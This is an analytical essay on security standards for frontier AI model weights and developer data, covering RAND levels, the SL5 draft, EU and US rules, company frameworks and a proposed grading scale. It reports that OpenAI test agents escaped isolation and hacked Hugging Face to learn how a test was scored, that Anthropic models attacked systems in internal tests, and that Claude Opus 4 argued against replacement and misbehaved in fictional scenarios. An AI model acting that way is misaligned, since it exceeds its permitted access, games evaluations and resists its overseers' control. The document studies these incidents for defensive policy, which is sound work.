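In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group with members from AI companies, government and the data centre industry, has since started to work out the details. Its first draft is Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026). The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue from which US agencies select their security controls. It adds requirements to existing controls in ten of the catalogue's families without restating the rest. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

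Under the draft, a developer keeps the weights in "enclaves" within a larger network that has no outside connections. Each enclave is inside one building and may run only code that the developer has tested and digitally signed. A physical limit on the outgoing connection caps how much data can leave, even if every other defence fails. Staff must carry anything larger out on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model at several sites. The rooms have radio shielding and normally no windows, and two specially vetted people must be present at all times.

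The draft also requires training data and other outside material to wait in a separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

This first version deals only with measures that take years to prepare. A developer can't add shielding to a finished data centre at short notice, and chip makers need years to design a processor that keeps the weights unreadable to the rest of the computer. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't yet know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

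Nevo, who led the RAND study, doubts in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the industry will reach that level alone. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The essay proposes government-owned data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and agrees with the security economists that companies left to themselves will invest too little in security.

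### What level have developers reached?

Developers don't publish audited security levels, so the evidence is mostly informal. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) gives the rating as below SL3.

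These estimates agree fairly well with *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary that puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. They suggest that the companies advanced by less than one level in a year and a half, while their models improved greatly. The commentary also mentions a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident illustrates how suppliers can be the least protected way in.

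### The scale does not say which assets need which level

A regulator who learns that a developer has reached SL3 knows that a crime syndicate would probably fail to steal the weights and that a determined intelligence agency might succeed. The regulator still doesn't know whether SL3 is enough, because that depends on what the model can do. SL3 would be a waste of money for a model no more capable than those anyone can download, but it might be far too low for a model that could help somebody cause an epidemic.

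RAND says its security levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required", but help people judge what a given set of measures is likely to achieve. This limit is reasonable for a technical study, because security engineers can estimate which attackers a measure would stop, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept.

The SL5 draft doesn't settle the matter either. It protects "covered models", meaning models that pass capability thresholds (stated levels of dangerous ability), but the developer decides which models need SL5. A company could implement everything in the draft and then decide that none of its models qualifies. The rule for choosing a required level has to come from somewhere else, such as a company policy or a statute.

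### More attacks, by better-equipped attackers

The scores from 2024 are also becoming outdated. In early November 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents because AI had made it so easy to find flaws in software. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

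Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new and that good practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen. The main change in the formula is therefore to *n*. If automation raises the number of attempts from 20 to 200 a year, with *p* still at 1 percent, the chance of at least one success rises from 18 to 87 percent. A company that has fixed the familiar weaknesses has a much lower *p*, so the extra attempts may make little difference to it.

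The attackers' skill may soon rise as well. On 1 December, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". A crime syndicate with such a model might carry out some attacks that RAND's experts considered feasible only for states.

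RAND defined its levels by the attackers a system can withstand, but an auditor will be tempted to check the list of measures instead, because that is easier. If attackers improve and the list stays the same, a company could carry out every SL3 measure on the 2024 list and no longer be at SL3. RAND expected its lists to need corrections. Auditors can partly address this by hiring skilled people to attempt a theft.

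### When the intruder is the developer's own AI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced that it had detected an automated attack, and OpenAI acknowledged days later that its models were responsible, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack.

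Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. The numbers are approximate because the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read it.

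Anthropic has the same problem as OpenAI. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems. Anthropic cited recent incidents, including cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests.

RAND's third class includes insiders, but the usual defences against them, such as background checks and the threat of prison, assume that they are human and do little against an AI agent. The scale of an attack can also differ, since few employees could bring 700 colleagues into a break-in within three days. The SL5 draft treats a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. It leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions, although many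 defences against states should help. For example, a physical limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever is trying to send the weights out.

A regulator assessing the risk to a store of logs should therefore ask which agents run near it and what they can access, as well as which outsiders might want it. If an agent opened users' conversations without authorisation, that would be a personal data breach even if no person had ordered it.

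### Why the scores cannot simply be added

Hugging Face was attacked for clues about a test, and it could hardly have predicted this from the sensitivity of its own data. Human thieves are usually more predictable because they look for something worth stealing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that closed models are attractive targets for everyone from amateurs to states because they are more capable. The risk of unlawful access therefore depends partly on sensitivity, and also on quantity, because a database of ten million customers attracts more thieves than one of ten thousand.

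Google DeepMind has used this connection to choose security levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes DeepMind's reasons for recommending SL2 for models that could help people make biological or similar weapons. DeepMind accepted that a leak could be very damaging, but thought the small groups with most to gain from such a model were unlikely to be able to steal it from a better-protected developer. This reasoning overlooks the possibility that one group steals the weights and another uses them. A crime syndicate with no interest in such weapons could sell or publish the weights, and Nevo points out that SL2 would not stop a syndicate.

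The risk also depends on the company's present security, so using the current risk to set the required security would be circular, as it would be with watertight separation. The regulator should instead base the required level on who would want the asset and what they are able to do, and consider existing defences only when checking whether the company meets that level.

Even then, the three criteria overlap. Suppose a regulator scores each from 1 to 5 and adds the results. Tests then show that a developer's new model could help design a virus, so its sensitivity score rises from 2 to 5. Foreign intelligence agencies now want the weights, so its unlawful-access score also rises from 2 to 5, although the servers and staff are the same. One discovery has raised the total by six points. If the tests had instead found a harmless capability that only petty criminals wanted to steal, neither score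 would have changed much.

The regulator can't fix this by ignoring one of the two effects, because the new model is both more likely to be stolen and more harmful if stolen. Expected harm is the probability of theft multiplied by the resulting harm, so if the discovery triples both, expected harm rises ninefold. Adding scores hides this relation and counts the same fact twice, as if it were two separate reasons for concern. Multiplying the scores would not be much better, since a 4 on such a scale does not mean twice the probability or harm of a 2. A proper calculation would need the actual probability that a particular attacker steals a particular model, and RAND's experts could not even agree on whether defence against the most capable states was possible.

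## What decides the required protection for weights today?

Most current rules for model weights base the required protection on what a model can do, which avoids the problem of combining scores. Typically, a developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, tests each new model for them, and adds security when a model reaches a capability threshold. The amount of material a company holds has almost no effect on the level of security required. But training compute, which is a kind of quantity, largely determines which companies the laws cover.

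### The EU's duty and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Their providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). "Adequate" is no more precise than "appropriate" in Article 32 of the GDPR. Unlike Article 32, Article 55 protects the model itself, so it covers weights that contain no personal data.

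Providers may use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter for the European Commission as independent experts. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A signatory first defines tiers for each systemic risk. It must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. For these four, the tiers must be measurable and defined by the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. The signatory also describes the security it would need at each tier. Each risk must be acceptable on its own, so being harmless at hacking does not offset a model's danger in biology. The highest-factor rule would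 give the same result.

The company then writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and likely future abilities. The Code doesn't mention foreign intelligence services here, though a company with a leading model would find it hard to claim that it doesn't expect them. The Code also sets no minimum on RAND's scale of security levels, and cites the RAND study only as an example of guidance with which a company can compare its measures.

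The Code is more specific about the measures themselves, which include these:

| Purpose | Measure |
| --- | --- |
| Account for every copy | An internal register of all devices and places that store weights |
| Make a stolen disk useless | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys stored in a secure chip |
| Prevent unnecessary access | A check at least every six months on which people and programs may reach the weights |
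| Make copying through the company's own software harder | Security reviews of that software and limits on its output |
| Reduce the danger from insiders | Background checks and few people with direct access |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Isolated environments for the model and any code it runs |

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, and it may phase the measures in as its models improve. An inspector can easily check whether the register exists, but it is harder to check whether the company chose the right attackers to defend against. The stricter security for a more dangerous model depends mainly on that choice.

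### The exemption for weaker models

A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This comes close to defining the sensitivity of weights as the capability they add to what is already public. The commitment also ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The exemption doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A model could be inferior to an open one on an overall index but much better at virology, so the exemption should apply only if the open model is better at every dangerous capability. A model that only matches an open one is not inferior to it, so a developer couldn't use the exemption until an open model surpassed its own.

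### Compute decides who is covered

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that line. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter criticised the threshold in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, to make it easier for providers to contest the presumption, and to explore thresholds that account for capabilities.

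The threshold can also miss capable models. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 above it and the more capable Kimi K2.5 below it. This doesn't harm Kimi's weight security, because its weights are already public, but it would matter if a company trained a model just as efficiently and kept the weights secret.

The main American laws set the line at 10^26 operations, ten times higher. Of the five models in the earlier table, only Grok 4 would exceed it, and that is based on a speculative estimate. A compute threshold is still useful because, before training starts, a developer can predict roughly how much computing it will use more reliably than what the model will be able to do.

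### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the main concern was how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. She did not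 name the companies. A company that ignores a request can receive another, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Similar doubts about whether it covers unreleased models would matter for theft, since a company's most valuable weights may belong to one. The Code also covers security during development, but a court might read the Act more narrowly.

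Inspections could also create a security risk. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex allows the Commission to request access to the weights and, to the extent necessary, to have the provider switch off logging that would track the inspectors. This stops the provider from watching how the Commission tests its model, but the provider might also fail to notice a thief using an inspector's account. The Commission's own security would therefore have to be very good.

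The Commission also has few specialists. Shortly before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Insiders may be able to help, because a company's engineers can often see poor security that outsiders can't. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a tool they can use to report suspected violations securely.

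### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's equivalent, the RAISE Act, on 27 March, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to IRMI, it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Illinois has also passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

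The Californian and New York laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Under the New York law, the framework must cover how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's law, SB 53, has much the same requirement. Companies can largely satisfy both laws and the EU Code with one document, and METR (2025) published a template that marks which parts come from the Code and which from SB 53.

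Neither state sets a minimum level of security. Suppose one company promises to keep out foreign intelligence agencies and falls slightly short, while another promises only to encrypt its weights and does so. The first may have violated its framework and the second has not, even though the first company's weights are much safer. Publishing the frameworks partly makes up for this, because customers, journalists and legislators can see how little the second company promised.

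The reporting rules also have a large gap. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" in New York if it results in death or bodily injury. California's definition is similar. An intelligence agency that quietly copied the weights would probably not hurt anyone for months, and by then it might be impossible to connect the injury with the theft. The Code handles this better because signatories should report a serious breach, such as the copying of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

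A developer must report a qualifying incident within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California. New York's attorney general announced a special unit to enforce the state's law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In early September 2026, its framework for reviewing leading models was still confidential, and a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate set of voluntary commitments.

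Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for deciding what they should check. Outside audits could still improve on the present situation, in which developers publish no audited security levels, but only if the standards set a required level of protection for weights.

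### What the companies promise

Since the laws leave the level to the companies, the companies' own policies matter a great deal. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. Each links particular abilities to particular security. The versions from 2025, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since changed in important ways, set these thresholds among others:

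| Policy | What the model can do | Security this triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly help people with basic scientific training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3, meant to stop most attackers but not states that target the company |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4, meant to stop states |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, or automate attacks on reasonably well-defended computers | "High" security controls |
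| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical": for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Not yet defined, so OpenAI would halt development until it had a standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Give significant help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks | SL2 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially speed up AI research | SL3 |
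| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automate the work of AI research teams | SL4 |

None of these thresholds depends on the size of the weights file or the number of users. Google DeepMind's levels also don't depend only on how severe the harm is, since the company sets a higher level for a model that speeds up AI research than for one that helps to make a weapon. As with its choice of SL2 for weapons, the reason is probably who would be likely to steal the model.

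Companies have both relaxed and tightened these promises. In May 2025, days before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard, it widened the group of insiders whom the standard doesn't claim to stop. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, under which it would have held back a model if the required protection was not ready. This removed the strongest consequence of crossing a threshold. Anthropic has also signed the EU Code, which allows signatories to continue developing a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable.

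OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI became stricter in other ways after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it announced that it now trains its leading models without live internet access. It also reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. These rules mainly guard against model misbehavior, but cutting off internet access during training should also make it harder for a human thief to get the weights out.

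### One model under two policies

If a developer's tests suggested that a new model could guide a biology graduate through making a known dangerous virus, the model would probably cross the first weapons threshold in Anthropic's May 2025 policy. Anthropic would not have to be certain of this to require more protection. That month, it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

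The weights would then need protection from criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and most employees. They would also need protection from state agencies that attack many companies at once, but not from an agency that had specifically targeted Anthropic. For example, the standard means that an engineer can't copy the weights without a colleague's approval and that data can leave the systems only slowly.

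Under Google DeepMind's policy, the same test result would probably lead to a recommendation of SL2. Unlike Anthropic's ASL-3, SL2 is not meant to stop a crime syndicate that spends a year trying to get the weights. The virus would be just as dangerous to people whether the model was stolen from Google or Anthropic.

The result changes again if the model's dangerous ability is hacking. Google DeepMind's policy would still recommend SL2, and OpenAI's would require "High" controls. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so the test would not by itself have triggered more security, though the company might have added some anyway. OpenAI describes its "High" controls by type of practice, such as access management and independent audits, rather than by the attackers they should stop, so an outsider can't easily place them on RAND's scale.

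### What capability thresholds get right and wrong

Capability is a better basis for setting weight security than any available measure of quantity, because the models that could do the most damage get the strongest protection, whatever their size. Developers also avoid the expense of tightly guarding harmless models.

However, this method relies on tests that may underestimate a model, because a thief with more time or better tools may get more out of it than the testers did. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60 points on a test of laboratory skills. The model scores 54 and so stays below the threshold, but a criminal group fine-tunes the stolen weights and reaches 65. To reduce this risk, the Code asks for testers who match the skill of likely misusers, and describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also requires a safety margin. With a margin of ten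 points, the company would have treated the model as having crossed the threshold. But nobody knows how large the margin should be, and a company that wants to avoid expensive security has reason to choose a small one.

Competent testers may also disagree about what a score means. A model may answer written questions about viruses better than an expert yet be of little use to a novice with no laboratory experience. Experiments in which novices do the laboratory work would be better evidence, but they are slow and expensive, and nobody can ethically let volunteers make a real weapon. That is one reason Anthropic treated being unable to rule out the danger as enough to require stronger protection. This precaution is sensible because a company can't undo a theft, though it may lead to expensive security for a harmless model.

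Timing is a harder problem because the weights exist from the first day of training, and someone could steal them before the developer has finished its tests. Strong security also takes a long time to build. If moving up a level takes 18 months and a developer finishes a new model every four months, it will finish four more models before the new protection is ready. Waiting for a test result is therefore too late, and the developer has to start building when it expects a future model to cross the threshold. The Code accordingly calls for signatories to estimate when they will reach the next tier. But a wrong estimate has no automatic consequence, and the protection may still be missing when the model arrives.

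The most serious legal weakness is that developers set their own thresholds. A company that signs the Code chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests, specifies which attackers to defend against and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2014 the Court of Justice objected to a law that let telephone companies weigh the cost of protecting call records, and AI developers have much more freedom under the Code. The defence is that the AI Office sees the unredacted framework and test results and can challenge them, and that legislators could hardly have written good biology thresholds into a statute in 2024. This is reasonable if the Office has enough experts to disagree with the companies, but the first formal requests are too recent to show whether it does.

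### Logs and corpora fall outside

All these rules focus on models. The American frameworks have to cover weights, and the three companies' thresholds trigger protection for weights. The Code's general measures, such as multi-factor authentication and prompt software updates, will help protect anything else on the same network. The Code also directs signatories to check training data for signs of tampering, but it doesn't specify how well they must keep training data or stored conversations secret.

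A company could therefore meet every threshold in its framework while a supplier keeps its licensed medical notes in a folder that anyone with the link can open. Passing a capability threshold would not change that, because the notes don't become more sensitive when the model gets better at biology. In the EU, Article 32 of the GDPR would still apply to the notes and to the personal data in users' conversations, and the protection it requires depends partly on the amount and sensitivity of the data. Developers of the most capable models must therefore use two separate grading systems, one for the model and one for personal data, and no current rule connects them.

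## Could a workable version of the standard be written?

A regulator who wanted one standard for everything an AI developer keeps would need a single scale for conversations, web pages and models. The obvious scale gives bad results, but they show fairly clearly what to change. It scores each asset on the Court's three criteria, which are quantity, sensitivity and risk of unlawful access, and then combines the scores.

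### Adding, multiplying and taking the highest score

Suppose the regulator scores four assets from 1 to 4 on each criterion: a large provider's chat logs, a public web crawl, the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and a master credential (here, an administrator's password that opens all the logs). The logs get only 3 for sensitivity because most conversations would not embarrass anyone. The password gets 4 because it exposes every conversation at once.

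| Asset | Quantity | Sensitivity | Access risk | Sum | Product | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat logs | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 36 | 4 |
| Public web crawl | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Frontier model's weights | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 4 |
| Master credential | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Adding the scores ranks the logs above the weights, and multiplying them gives the logs more than twice the weights' score. The weights lose points for being a single object, even though a thief needs only one copy. The password also ranks below the logs under both methods, so a company that followed either ranking would guard the password less well than the conversations it opens. A thief could then get the conversations by stealing the password.

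The highest-factor rule avoids both mistakes but gives everything a 4. The company would have to guard web pages that anybody can download as strictly as a model that might help someone cause an epidemic. American agencies can use that rule for their computer systems because each of their grades measures harm. A large quantity of data can be harmless, so a 4 for quantity alone shouldn't set the level.

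Data protection authorities have also disagreed about how to combine scores. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013), which the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote with Greek and German data protection experts, grades breaches after they happen. It multiplies a score for the type and context of the data by a score for how easily someone could identify the people, then adds points for circumstances such as malicious intent. The ICO, the UK's data protection authority, has an advisory version that adds all three scores. If the context score is 4 and the identification score is 0.25, multiplying them gives 1 and adding them gives 4.25. Multiplying makes more sense if the identification score represents the share of people a thief could identify, so a regulator has to decide what that score represents before choosing how to combine them.

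ENISA's method would handle the password better than the table does. It has no separate category for credentials, and the assessor rates them by the data they give access to. The assessor also leaves the number of people affected out of the score and only flags it to the authority, although the volume of data can raise the context score.

### Replacing quantity with harm

The regulator can fix the scale by replacing quantity with the harm that would follow if an intruder took everything they could in one break-in. For weights, that is the full set. For logs, it may be the whole store, or a third of it if the company has really separated its regions. The number of people matters only as far as it makes the harm worse.

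A leak can harm the people the material describes, or it can harm anyone if the thief misuses what was stolen. An assessor should grade these two kinds of harm separately, since a model may be very dangerous without describing anybody. The asset's level is the higher of the two grades. The company's own losses don't count, because it already has good reason to prevent them.

The levels could look like this:

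| Level | Worst realistic result if one copy leaks | Proof the company must give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Little that public material doesn't already make possible | None beyond ordinary good practice |
| 2 | Harm that most victims can repair, such as fraud that a bank refunds | A written security plan, open to inspection |
| 3 | Lasting harm, such as blackmail, a lost job or a hospital shutdown | A yearly outside audit |
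| 4 | Many deaths, or lasting harm to a whole country | Outside specialists try to steal the asset and fail |

The risk of unlawful access then determines which attackers the defences must withstand. RAND's five classes of attacker would work for this, and RAND has already extended them from weights to algorithmic insights. A requirement such as "level 3 against crime syndicates" would therefore combine a level, which sets how good the company's proof must be, with a class of attacker that the company must prove its defences can withstand.

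Keeping the two parts separate avoids counting one fact twice in a total. A discovery that a model could help design a virus may still raise both, as it should. A method for training models cheaply might interest foreign governments but do the public little harm if it leaked. The required level of protection would be low, and the company could decide how much to spend on protecting it.

### The four assets again

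| Asset | Harm to people described | Harm through misuse | Level | Attackers to withstand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat logs | 3 | 2 | 3 | Crime syndicates, perhaps states |
| Public web crawl | 1 | 1 | 1 | Amateurs |
| Frontier model's weights | 1 | 4 | 4 | States |
| Master credential | 3 | 2 | 3 | The same as for the logs |

The weights now rank first. They get a 4 because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes, someone who obtained them could remove the safeguards and redistribute the model on a large scale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also supports a high access risk. It describes the finished weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target and says many people have access to them because so many teams work on training. A model would get a 1 for misuse if open models had overtaken it in every dangerous ability.

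The password gets the same level as the logs. The crawl drops to level 1 if the developer has removed the working keys and the scanned passports. The scale also treats the clinic with 3,000 HIV results more sensibly than a threshold based on the number of people would. The clinic's records reach level 3 because exposure could do its patients lasting harm, while the retailer's 30 million delivery addresses probably reach only level 2.

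These grades concern secrecy, but the Court also required integrity, so an assessor would have to grade the data again for tampering. The crawl could be at level 1 for secrecy and level 4 for integrity, because a few hundred poisoned pages can plant a backdoor in the model. Its integrity level should match the harm that the finished model could do if somebody corrupted it.

Grading would still require a good deal of judgement. The logs of a provider with a billion users might deserve a 4, since a foreign intelligence service could search them for the secrets of ministers and soldiers. Taking the higher grade also assumes that a 3 for misuse is about as bad as a 3 for exposure. No measurement can establish whether blackmailing 50,000 people is worse than an attack that closes one hospital for a week, so legislators would have to settle such comparisons by giving examples.

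The regulator also has to define "realistic" by stating a probability below which assessors may ignore an outcome, because counting every conceivable disaster would put almost everything at level 4. That probability should be much lower for a million deaths than for a fraud whose victims are refunded. Suppose experts put the chance that a stolen model leads to an epidemic with a million deaths at one in a thousand. The theft would most likely kill nobody, but the expected loss is 1,000 lives, and an assessor who ignored outcomes that unlikely would grade the model far too low.

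### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear regulators have graded security by type and quantity for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends protection for nuclear material in a document called INFCIRC/225, which divides the material into three categories. Category I needs the strictest protection. NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, a US regulation, reproduces the thresholds, which include these for material that has not been in a reactor:

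| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g | Over 15 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg | Over 15 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10 and 20 percent | No amount | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg |

Mass is a sensible measure because nobody can build a bomb from a gram of plutonium. Type matters too. DFAT's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, an Australian government paper, explains that a bomb needs less uranium in total when the uranium is more highly enriched. The IAEA gives each type its own thresholds, much as the American rule on bulk data does, rather than adding a score for type to a score for mass. Holders of amounts below the thresholds should still follow at least "prudent management practice".

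Guarding a few kilograms of nuclear material is also effective. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a group without state backing could possibly build a crude nuclear device from public information, so access to the material is generally considered the main obstacle. Access to weights is a similar obstacle for a criminal who has computers but could never afford to train a leading model.

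The comparison fails mainly because weights can be copied. An inventory may reveal a theft of plutonium because the owner has less left, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place and can make many more copies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that copying even terabytes would be trivial for somebody with unthrottled access. More plutonium brings a thief closer to a bomb, but a second copy of the weights adds almost nothing, so a table of amounts for weights would need only one threshold, at the first complete copy.

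A table of dangerous models would also be badly out of date within a year, because open models keep catching up with closed ones, whereas plutonium stays as dangerous as it was. The IAEA published the current version of its recommendations in 2011 and is only now revising it, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

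Other parts of nuclear practice transfer better. Many governments define a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to withstand. If governments did the same for AI, developers could no longer choose which attackers to defend against, as the EU Code of Practice largely lets them do. NTI also reports that insiders took part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. That is a good reason for levels 3 and 4 to require defences against insiders, even at a company that has never caught an employee stealing.

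### Destruction, and a promise to keep old models

In addition to the three criteria, the Court in 2014 required irreversible destruction of the data when the storage period ended, storage within the EU and independent supervision. It also objected to letting companies weigh the cost of security.

Destruction suits logs well, since they eventually stop serving their purpose and deleting them benefits the people whose data they contain. But in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic, a leading developer, committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases or uses significantly within the company, for at least as long as the company exists.

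Anthropic gives several reasons for preserving the weights of retired models. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. Its most speculative reason is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to prevent it. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will reduce such behaviour. If that works, preserving weights could slightly lower the risk that a model acts against its developer.

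Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights doesn't directly conflict with a legal duty to destroy them, because the constitution it wrote for its Claude models makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete. Legislators would still have to decide whether such a requirement is worth having. Destroying weights that contain no personal data would usually achieve little, because their existence exposes nobody and the danger from a theft shrinks as open models improve.

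The exception is a retired model that still has a dangerous ability no open model can match. The developer could keep its weights encrypted on drives with no network connection and divide the key among several people. This would keep Anthropic's promise, which doesn't require old models to stay online. But Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying users after retiring it on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. That model dates from March 2024, so a thief would gain little from it. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again, and some of those could be more dangerous.

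A reasonable rule would let developers choose between destroying retired weights and keeping them disconnected until open models match them in every dangerous ability. Weights that have memorised patients' records need a stricter rule, because exposing a diagnosis can still harm a patient after better models appear.

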